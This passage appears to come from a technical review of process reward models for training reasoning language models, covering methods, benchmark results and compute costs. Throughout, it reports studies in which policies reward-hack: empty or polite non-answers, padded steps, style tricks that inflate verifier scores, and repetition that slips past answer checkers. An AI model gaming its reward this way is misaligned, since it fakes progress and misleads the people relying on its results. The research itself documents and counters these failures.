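PURE's PRM can give bad steps negative scores. If a solution's steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, summing the scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.4, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. Training then reinforces the opening steps that led to the mistake and barely discourages the mistake itself. PURE instead gives the first three steps a return of −0.6 and the last a return of 0. This penalizes the sound opening steps along with the mistake, as an outcome reward would, so PURE loses some of the precision that step rewards were meant to provide.

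To implement this, the team multiplies each score by a weight and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. The team used T = 0.1, which did better than 0.01 or 1 in a short comparison.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows results from training in which the PRM scored solutions to every problem and a program also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems.

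| Starting model | Before training | PRM alone | Checked answers alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The first row needs some correction because the five benchmark scores printed for the PRM alone average 48.3%, so it seems to have tied with checked answers. The combination's five-point lead came mostly from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where it scored 82.5% and checked answers alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averaged about 0.6 points. The combination also led on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Runs with the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of checked answers alone.

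These scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out what happened later. When rewards were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lasted until step 270. The PRM's reward then rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The team saw reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment.

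### What the policies wrote instead of solutions

Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause. When the rewards were summed, the policy learned to plan without calculating. For a problem asking for the sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven titled steps naming the identities to use but never put in a number. Planning steps tended to score higher than steps that attempted a calculation, and summing the rewards widened the gap.

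A badly chosen baseline led the policy to write everything as one step. The baseline is the expected result that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. At first the team subtracted an average step score at every step, so when two responses had the same total score, the one with more steps had more subtracted. The PRM used blank lines to divide text into steps, so the policy stopped writing them. One single-step response sets up a triangle's coordinates wrongly and finds a length of √545 when the right answer is 30. Computing the baseline by token removed this incentive.

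The most common failure in the PRM-only runs was that the policy gave no solution and instead wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. This PRM scores steps from left to right with no information about what follows, and a polite sentence contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help when that is the only score. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main runs, presumably because "Thank you." never matches a known answer.

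### Tests of public PRMs in 2026

Tiwari and colleagues found much the same behaviour with PRMs that other groups had released. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. When they used the minimum step score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

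With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the team used the score of the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 4%, and the responses were elaborate but wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team had GPT-4o reword responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's responses had scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain.

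Ordinary tests hadn't exposed this weakness. Before training, rewording a solution changed either company's PRM scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The policy had evidently found phrasings that change the PRM's scores but seldom occur in normal solutions. A more aggressive test was also misleading. The team used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average from 0.237 to 0.954, but none raised the score of Qwen's PRM, which then failed completely in training. One result did hint at the weakness. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07 on average, so its scores depended little on the question.

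These runs were close to a worst case. The AIME problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, and none of the reward depended on the answer.

Averaging the step scores is another way to stop long responses from piling up reward, but padding can still raise an average. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the exact effect. Adding m steps with an average score of ū to a solution of k steps with an average of r̄ changes the average by

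$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding six steps of confident checking, with an average score of 0.95, would raise a four-step solution's mean step score from 0.60 to 0.81. Adding steps can't raise the minimum score, because the lowest original score is still there.

Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions, made the final answer wrong, and searched for edits that would still raise the score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. On GSM8K they found 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores and one when they used the minimum. On the harder MATH-500 problems they found 41 and 19, but the largest gain was 0.232 with the average and only 0.020 with the minimum. A control experiment with edits not meant to sound convincing produced 47 successes, all from padding. The effect also depends on the PRM. With a PRM from another group, RLHFlow, the largest gain on GSM8K was 0.005.

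Because this search edited finished solutions and did not train a policy, it shows which exploits exist but not how soon training would find them. Using the minimum step score protects against padding but not against a policy that writes almost nothing, as the empty responses show.

### Tying step rewards to the final answer

Conditional Reward Modeling changes what the PRM predicts. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define h(t) as the probability that step t is where the reasoning goes irreparably wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The chance that the solution is still sound after step t is then

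$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)$$

This verifier's score after the last step is its predicted chance that the final answer is correct. Training raises that score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones, and also teaches the verifier to locate the first wrong step. Many ordinary PRMs learn only from step labels, so their training doesn't require their scores to agree with the outcome.

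The reward for each step is the change in the logarithm of S, which simplifies to

$$r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

This follows an established result in reward shaping that adding the change in some measure of progress to the original reward doesn't alter which policy is best. Since a probability is never above 1, the reward is never positive, and extra steps can't raise the total. If the 0.9 and 0.2 in the earlier example are the chances that a step is sound, the five-step solution gets −0.53 and the twenty-step solution −3.61, so the five-step solution correctly ranks higher.

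The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several learned rewards and no checked answers. With an ordinary PRM, responses became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell as the reward rose. With Conditional Reward Modeling, MATH-500 accuracy climbed during training, and the team saw no such collapse. This method averaged 48.5% across six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary PRM and 42.2% for PURE. Adding checked answers raised its average only to 49.7%.

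This is the best evidence that a learned step reward can work without an answer check, but it comes from one policy with 7 billion parameters, and some of the benchmarks are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, adding checked answers appeared to lower accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems. The formula may also leave a gap, because a response with no steps has a total of zero, the highest possible. The method therefore relies on the model rating a vacuous opening line as unlikely to end in a correct answer.

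### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Another approach keeps the rule-based reward in charge. In *ReCode*, a method for training models to write code, the policy's reasoning earns a reward only if the program passes all its tests. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, define the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

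where R_out is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and R_proc is a learned score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning as a whole. However good its reasoning looks, a failing program can't earn more than a passing one in the same format. On a set of coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% with outcome and format rewards, and 58.5% with the gated reward added.

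Later methods set the gate differently. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a visual search agent, multiplies the outcome by the process score, so a lucky correct answer earns nothing if its reasoning scores zero. *StructReward* (2026), designed for problems that combine text and images, gives every correct answer 0.25, plus up to about 0.86 for steps that match a reference. A wrong answer can earn only the 0.10 for correct formatting.

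With gating, GRPO can also learn from a group in which every response is correct, since the process scores can still differ. But which responses training favours within such a group depends only on the learned score. GRPO also magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If half of the responses score 0.80 for reasoning and half score 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, even though the 0.02 gap may be noise. A policy could still drift towards a style that the reward model overrates, as long as its answers stayed correct.

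Gating process rewards on the outcome is least useful on hard questions. If every response is wrong, the gate withholds all process rewards and the model learns nothing, just when step scores could have helped most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training an agent, reports that gating stopped the agent from earning higher rewards for worse performance. Gating worked there because the outcome measure gave partial credit, so enough attempts earned some reward. For harder tasks, the paper recommends training on worked examples first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier questions. Gan and colleagues do the opposite and use step scores only when a whole group of responses has failed, so they rely on the PRM when there is no correct answer to offset its errors.

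Developers can also switch the process reward off before the policy learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes this for a video-editing agent. With a fixed process reward, the process score rose while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered an edit. It hit the limit in 44.1% of its rollouts, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome counted. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then scored about the same on three types of task as it did with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

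### Is reward hacking inevitable?

DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable fits the evidence well when a conventional PRM is the only reward. All of Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only experiments ended in hacking, as did both of Tiwari and colleagues' runs. Cheng and colleagues also call hacking inevitable in that setting. Conditional Reward Modeling is the main exception.

*DeepSeek-R1* makes a broader claim, that hacking "inevitably" follows once a model-based PRM "is introduced", which would include a PRM used alongside a rule-based reward. Results for that combination are mixed. Adding raw step scores to an answer reward failed badly in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But Clip and Delta, taking the minimum step score with some checked answers, and gating each produced policies at least as good as those trained with outcome rewards. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong for runs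 of this size. These runs support a narrower claim, that hacking is likely when step rewards can accumulate or when nothing in the reward depends on the answer.

PURE's PRM-only policy failed at step 270, after about 138,000 responses, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for nearly 39 times as long. A remedy that works for 500 steps might fail at 5,000, and none of these studies ran long enough to test this.

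Developers commonly penalise a policy for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, but this would also have given DeepSeek less protection. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the penalty was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move a long way over the run. Even a strong penalty may not be enough. Gao and colleagues gave the penalty a weight a hundred times larger, though with a different reward scale, and their policy still learned to pad its solutions within one epoch.

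The effect of model size is harder to judge. The PRM experiments used policies of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. A larger policy may be better at finding a PRM's mistakes, but it also solves more problems correctly, so it relies less on those mistakes to earn rewards. The small policy that stopped attempting AIME problems had almost no other way to earn a reward.

### Gaps in answer checking

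A policy can also exploit whatever a fixed rule ignores. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined an answer checker with a PRM whose rewards they had doubled. At step 361, a few responses that were highly repetitive or cut off at the length limit passed the checker for the first time. The checker compared only the answer, so these responses received full marks, and training reinforced the repetition. By step 365, both reward and accuracy had collapsed.

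The team tried giving no reward to responses in which a program detected repeated text. The policy then learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program missed. The PRM didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it. Both rewards failed, and the doubled weight on the PRM may have contributed.

Test suites for code have similar gaps. Fan and colleagues describe a program for recognising perfect squares, written by a model trained without a reasoning reward. The program didn't allow for negative numbers, but it passed the basic tests and failed only on a more thorough set. *VeriGate* describes outcome rewards as hard to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", and a thin set of tests doesn't meet that condition.

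A model can still gain much less by fooling an answer checker, which gives a fixed reward once per response, and only for an answer that matches or a program that passes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a policy could earn many times the reward for a correct answer without solving anything.

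## What does it cost to run and retrain a verifier during training?

DeepSeek's last objection to PRMs was that retraining one takes extra computing resources and complicates the training pipeline. The amount of extra computation depends mostly on where the new labels come from. Producing Monte Carlo labels for every new response could take hundreds of times as much computation as generating the responses. Labels that only record whether the final answer was right take no extra computation, because a rule-based reward already produces them. Retraining a verifier on those labels made each training step take 28% longer in one measurement and almost four times as long in another.

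### What the training loop holds in memory

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training system with four modules. The rollout module samples responses from the policy. The inference module runs any learned reward model and the reference model, an earlier copy of the policy used to limit drift. Another module computes rule-based rewards. The training module then updates the policy and, if the algorithm has one, the value model.

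The rule-based module loads no model into GPU memory. Running a program against many tests can still be slow, so DeepSeek ran this module alongside the others to hide the delay.

The table shows what changes when a developer who uses GRPO adds a PRM with 7 billion parameters.

| | Rule-based reward only | With a frozen PRM | With a retrained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the loop | Policy, reference | Policy, reference, PRM | Policy, reference, PRM |
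| Models being updated | Policy | Policy | Policy, PRM |
| Memory for the PRM | None | About 14 GB | About 112 GB |
| Extra work on each response | None | PRM reads it once | PRM reads it and learns from it |
| New labels for the PRM | None | None | Needed throughout training |

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter value model and its optimiser need 112 GB of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen model needs only its weights, usually two bytes per parameter, while a model in training also needs gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

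Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a learned reward already involves four models: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the reference model. GRPO with a rule-based reward needs only two, which is much of its appeal to engineers.

DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model on the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A process reward model of that size would need about 1.3 terabytes of memory if frozen, or 10.7 terabytes during training at 16 bytes per parameter. The 512 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero have about 41 terabytes in total. DeepSeek's system moves each model off the GPUs when the module using it finishes, so the models don't all have to fit at once, but moving them takes time. Wu and colleagues say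 that an extra model in GPU memory also forces developers to use smaller batches, which slows training.

Scoring a response with a PRM takes roughly a third of the computation of training the PRM on it. An ordinary PRM can also score each step of a finished response in one pass, whereas the policy has to write the response one token at a time. Besta and colleagues rate the overhead of process rewards as high, but mainly for designs that call the model repeatedly or search over continuations. Generative PRMs are slow too, because they write out their analysis.

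### Why a frozen verifier goes out of date

A PRM learns from responses written by one version of the policy, but training then changes how the policy writes. The word "wait" was nearly absent from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The combined count of about ten words that signal reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. A PRM trained on responses from the first few thousand steps would have had few training examples of the policy interrupting itself, but would later have had to score many.

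Reward hacking makes the problem worse, because it fills responses with text that the PRM overrates.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) paired right and wrong responses from the policy and measured how often a verifier scored the right one higher. A frozen verifier was highly accurate at first but gradually became less accurate as training went on. When they kept updating the same verifier on new responses, its accuracy rose, and the policy trained with it also did better. The test compares whole responses, so it doesn't measure how accurate the scores for individual steps were.

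### The price of fresh labels

Suppose DeepSeek had used a PRM for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and kept it up to date with Monte Carlo labels. In each rollout phase, the policy generated 8,192 responses, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches for training. The following calculation is only illustrative because it assumes 100 steps per response and eight completions per step.

Each response would need 800 completions, and each rollout phase would need about 6.6 million. A completion starts partway through a response, so on average it is about half as long as the full response. Labelling would therefore require generating about 400 times as many tokens as the policy's own responses contain.

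Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 H800 GPU hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. If generating responses took half of that time, labelling them all would take about 20 million GPU hours and cost about $40 million. The 512 GPUs that finished the actual run in 198 hours would need about four and a half years for the labelling.

A sensible developer would label far less. A binary search for the first error in a 100-step response needs about seven tests instead of 100, which reduces the labelling to about 28 times the original tokens. Also labelling only one response in a hundred would reduce it to about 0.28 times. That would cost about $28,000 over the whole run and produce about 53,000 labelled responses, somewhat fewer than the 75,000 in PRM800K.

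Cost alone therefore didn't rule out retraining a PRM. The quality of the automated labels is a bigger concern. Binary search assumes that a solution stays wrong after its first error, which is a poor assumption for a model that corrects itself. Monte Carlo labels are also least reliable on hard questions.

### How PRIME retrains a verifier on outcome labels

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues developed at about the same time as DeepSeek-R1, avoids step labels altogether. Its verifier is a language model, and its score for a response comes from comparing that model with a frozen reference model:

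$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here y is the response, π_φ is the verifier, π_ref is the reference and β is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the verifier finds the response more probable than the reference does. A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per token. Each term is that token's process reward. Cui and colleagues call these rewards implicit because no part of the model outputs a score directly.

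To train the verifier, PRIME needs only the outcome reward r_o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for an ordinary PRM, but with one label for the whole response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1-r_o)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\,\big]$$

where σ converts the total score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the terms in the four steps of the earlier algebra solution add up to +0.2, +0.1, −1.4 and −0.1. The total is −1.2, which σ turns into a 23% chance that the answer is right. The answer is wrong, so training pushes the total lower still.

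The outcome label doesn't show which step was wrong, so the verifier has to learn this from many examples. Training raises the probability of phrases that occur in both right and wrong solutions about as often as it lowers it, but repeatedly lowers the probability of phrases found mainly in wrong solutions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of verifier, argues theoretically that the verifier learns process rewards as a by-product of learning outcomes. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement. Outcome labels may be enough, but the *Math-Shepherd* labels are noisy, so better step labels might have helped.

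In each round of training, PRIME does the following:

1. The policy writes several responses to each question, four in the main experiments, and a rule checks the answers.
2. A filter keeps questions of medium difficulty, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as those with a mix of right and wrong responses.
3. The verifier and the reference read the responses, and their probabilities give the token rewards.
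4. The verifier learns from the outcome labels on the same responses.
5. The policy learns from the outcome and token rewards together.

In the simplest version, the credit for token t is

$$A_t = r_o(y) + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s)$$

For the algebra solution, this gives −1.2, −1.4, −1.5 and −0.1 at the start of the four steps. The faulty third step gets the largest penalty, but the two sound steps before it get penalties nearly as large, as they did in DeepSeek's 2024 version of GRPO with step rewards.

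PRIME also removes the need to train a reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The verifier starts as a copy of the policy's starting model, which is also the reference model, so every reward is zero at first. This worked better than starting from a verifier trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses from other models. Cui and colleagues suspect the extra data hurt because those responses were unlike the policy's own.

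### What PRIME gained and what it cost

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, first on worked examples and then with PRIME. Training with PRIME improved its average on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone would have provided part of that gain, so a better test of the verifier is to compare PRIME with the same algorithm without it. In that comparison, PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. It scored 3.7% higher on the benchmarks after 800 steps, and about 4.4% higher with 16 responses per question instead of four.

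PRIME also improved results when the team combined it with GRPO, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE. The implicit scores helped much more as rewards than as a value model's predictions. This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO did best when it relied least on its value model.

The team timed the average training step, in seconds:

| | Outcome rewards only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 282.4 | 281.7 |
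| Updating the policy | 157.9 | 156.6 |
| Updating the verifier | 0 | 150.9 |
| Everything else | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| Total | 530.7 | 680.3 |

Updating the verifier took about as long as updating the policy, as expected for two models of the same size. The total time per step was 28% higher, though the paper's text gives 24%. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps and about half the time. It used no extra GPU memory because the software moved the other models to ordinary memory while the verifier trained.

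Wu and colleagues measured a far larger overhead when they ran PRIME on eight A800 GPUs. Each step took 1,068 seconds, compared with 272 for GRPO. Computing rewards and advantages took 475 seconds, and updating the models took 382, compared with 76 for GRPO, which updates only its policy. When both methods used similar difficulty filters on the responses to each question, PRIME averaged 33.4% on seven benchmarks after 432 steps, and GRPO averaged 32.3%. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they scored about the same, with 20.9% for PRIME and 21.0% for GRPO.

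The two teams' results can't both be typical. If a verifier cuts the number of training steps to 40% of what it would otherwise be, it saves time as long as each step takes less than 2.5 times as long. PRIME's steps were well under that limit in Cui and colleagues' runs but well over it in Wu and colleagues'. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and differences in available memory and in how the software moves models around could account for much of the gap.

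Implicit rewards may also be less dependable than a PRM's direct scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that they generalise worse to unfamiliar text, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. Constant retraining should limit this problem in PRIME, since the verifier keeps learning from the policy's latest responses, but a developer who relies on retraining can't save money by freezing the verifier.

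### VinePPO: sampling instead of a verifier

If a verifier goes out of date, a developer can do without one and ask the current policy to finish the solution. VinePPO pauses at each step of a response, has the policy write K completions from there, and uses the share that succeed as the value of that point:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

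Here s_t is the response up to step t, η_k is a completion and R is its outcome reward. The second formula gives the advantage of an intermediate step, or how much the step changed the chance of success. If six of nine completions succeed after step 2 of the algebra solution and only one succeeds after step 3, step 3 gets an advantage of −0.56. The two sound steps before it get advantages near zero if they left the chance of success unchanged, so this method doesn't penalize them for step 3.

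VinePPO uses the same kind of sampling as Monte Carlo labelling, but to estimate advantages rather than to label steps as correct or incorrect. This purpose is more suitable because the sampling estimates the policy's chance of success, which is what an advantage should measure but is a poor guide to whether a step is correct. The estimates also can't go out of date, because they come from the current policy.

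Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using nine completions per reasoning step. It beat PPO, GRPO and several other methods on both datasets with both models. Its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's on the smaller model and up to twice as long on the larger one. Even so, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger, because it needed far fewer training steps. Using only three completions or one made each training step faster but slowed training overall.

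To see why PPO lagged behind, the VinePPO paper compared PPO's value model with near-exact values for each step, computed from 256 completions per step. The value model's predictions came within 0.05 of these values at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO's. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the value model did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data.

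The compute needed would rise steeply with response length. If each response had 100 steps, sampling nine completions per step would mean 900 completions, or about 450 times as many tokens as the original response. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so much of this sampling would go to steps that deserve little credit or blame. Developers could save a lot of compute by sampling only at the steps that seem to matter, provided that identifying those steps took little compute.

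### SPRO: using the policy as its own verifier

Wu and colleagues' own method, Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization (SPRO), computes PRIME's log-ratio with the policy itself, so training needs only the policy and the reference model, as in GRPO with a rule-based reward. Computing SPRO's rewards took 0.2 seconds per step. The whole step took 228 seconds, less than GRPO's 272, because the policy learned to write shorter responses.

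Wu and colleagues report that SPRO needed 29% of GRPO's GPU hours and 15% of PRIME's to reach the same accuracy. SPRO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from GRPO's 34.2% to 38.6%, a relative gain of 12.9%.

Training without the verifier was unstable until the team changed how it computed advantages. When the team used the policy's log-ratios in PRIME's formula, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 11.4% between steps 120 and 160. Using the running total of the log-ratios delayed the collapse until about step 412. Training stayed stable to step 596, the last one reported, only after the team also compared responses at the same token position.

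Because SPRO has no independent judge of the reasoning, it can share out credit with little extra compute but can't check whether a step is right. The policy's responses in these tests averaged under 1,400 tokens, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. For that model, the team reported SPRO's progress but no GRPO run for comparison.

### When a verifier pays for itself

A rule-based reward costs little to compute, but it can waste a lot of expensive responses. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is wasted in this way is

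$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's groups of 16 responses, almost every group provides a training signal when the policy solves the question half the time. When it solves the question 5% of the time, 44% of groups provide no signal, and at 1%, 85% provide none. At 1%, the policy needs more than 100 responses, on average, to get one useful group. If the chains of thought are long, those responses can easily total more than a million tokens. A verifier that could recognise partial progress might make use of the responses that are otherwise wasted.

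PRIME doesn't recover those responses because its filter removes questions where every response is right or every response is wrong. Its savings come from assigning credit more precisely within groups that contain both right and wrong responses. Gan and colleagues, by contrast, improved on GRPO by using their PRM only on groups where every response had failed. Developers can also avoid much of the waste without a verifier by choosing questions of suitable difficulty.

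The published time comparisons are below. A total under 1 means that the method with finer-grained credit was faster to reach the same result.

| Comparison | Time per step | Total time to match |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME and outcome rewards only (Cui and colleagues) | 1.28 times | About 0.5 times |
| PRIME and GRPO (Wu and colleagues) | 3.9 times | About 1.9 times |
| VinePPO and PPO, 7-billion-parameter model | Up to 2 times | 0.66 times |
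| VinePPO and PPO, 1.1-billion-parameter model | Up to 5 times | 0.33 times |
| SPRO and GRPO (Wu and colleagues) | 0.84 times | 0.29 times |

The 1.9 figure is inferred from SPRO's savings over each method. The VinePPO comparisons also favor VinePPO, since PPO has to train a value model and GRPO doesn't.

These experiments used small models and short responses, and the compute each method needs would grow by a different amount in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Monte Carlo sampling takes much more compute with long responses, because they contain more steps and each completion is longer. Long responses could make PRIME's overhead proportionally smaller, because generating text one token at a time would take up more of each training step. If PRIME's overhead had stayed at 28%, it would have added about 28,000 GPU hours to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, or $57,000. At the ratio Wu and colleagues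 measured, it would have added about 295,000 hours, or $590,000. Neither estimate includes the engineers' time or the failed runs that come with training a second model.

DeepSeek could have spent either amount if it had expected a large enough gain, and it later retrained a verifier for its proof-writing model, DeepSeekMath-V2. But in January 2025, its rule-based reward was still improving its policy after thousands of steps, and the company had no published evidence that a retrained PRM would do better at that scale.

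## Would a perfectly accurate step verifier remove the objections?

DeepSeek objected that PRMs make mistakes and take too much computation, problems that better models could eventually solve. Two other objections would apply even to a PRM that scored every step correctly. Moonshot's Kimi Team suspected that penalising wrong steps would make a policy less likely to learn to recover from them. OpenAI and Google later found that penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought can train it to leave things out.

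Both objections concern training, so neither applies to a developer who uses a perfect PRM only to choose among finished solutions.

### Moonshot's case for useful mistakes

*Kimi k1.5* compares two next steps from the same partial solution, one that leads directly to the right answer and one that contains errors. Even a perfect value model would give the faulty step a lower value, so standard training would penalise it. The Kimi Team hypothesised that exploring the faulty step is still valuable if the policy recovers, because the policy learns from trial and error.

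Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It takes a wrong step, which lowers the chance to 20%, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Step-level advantage | Advantage from outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Recovery | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The step-level advantages add up to +0.5, the same advantage that outcome training gives the whole response. The methods differ only in how they divide credit among the steps. Outcome training reinforces the wrong step along with the recovery, which Moonshot saw as a benefit.

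But only two in ten responses that take this wrong step recover, so outcome training gives the step +0.5 twice and −0.5 eight times. The average is −0.3, the same as the step-level advantage. Step-level training then gives recovery +0.8 and failure −0.2, while outcome training gives them +0.5 and −0.5, so both methods favour recovery by a margin of 1. For standard policy-gradient training, exact step-level advantages therefore remove noise without changing the average update. The match is only approximate in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation.

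An exact value model also stops penalising a mistake once the policy can reliably repair it. In the example, suppose half of all responses take the wrong step and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half succeed 80% of the time, which gives the overall 50%. If the policy learns to recover from the wrong step 80% of the time, that step no longer lowers the chance of success, and its advantage rises to zero.

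A PRM that judges correctness would keep penalising a wrong step even if the model later repairs it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each wrong step loses 0.6. A cautious policy that solves 60% of problems without error, and fails each of the rest after one wrong step, averages a reward of 0.36. An exploratory policy that makes one wrong step in every problem but repairs it 90% of the time averages 0.30. Training would favour the cautious policy, which solves far fewer problems, even though every step label is accurate. Moonshot's argument is therefore stronger against this kind of PRM than against the value models it was aimed at.

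VinePPO's lead over GRPO is indirect evidence that fairly accurate step-level credit doesn't hinder a policy. But the solutions in those tests were short, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well a model recovers from mistakes in a long chain of thought. DeepSeek's finding that PPO did better when it relied less on its value model fits Moonshot's hypothesis, but an inaccurate value model would explain it just as well. A more direct test would train two copies of a reasoning model, one with near-exact step-level advantages and one with outcome rewards, and compare how often each recovers from a planted mistake.

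### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help a policy learn faster. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of it, potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to every partial solution. Each step then earns the change in that number:

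$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

s_t is the partial solution before the step and s_{t+1} is the partial solution after it. (The general version also discounts later rewards, which developers rarely do for language models.) Adding up the step rewards cancels every potential except the first and last. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the question alone. Every response to that question gets the same extra amount, however many steps it has, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

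The earlier example fits this form if the potential is the policy's chance of success. The wrong step earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The recovery ends the response, where the potential is 0, so it earns the outcome reward of 1 plus 0 − 0.2, or 0.8. A response that fails after the same wrong step earns −0.3 and then −0.2. The successful response totals 0.5 and the failed one −0.5, each 0.5 below its outcome reward. The exploratory policy would therefore still score higher than the cautious one.

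The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. A bad potential can slow learning or steer a short training run toward a worse policy, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards that add up PRM scores, because those totals depend on the intermediate steps a policy takes. The process version of GRPO that DeepSeek tested in 2024 uses rewards of this kind.

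### Measuring progress with a second policy

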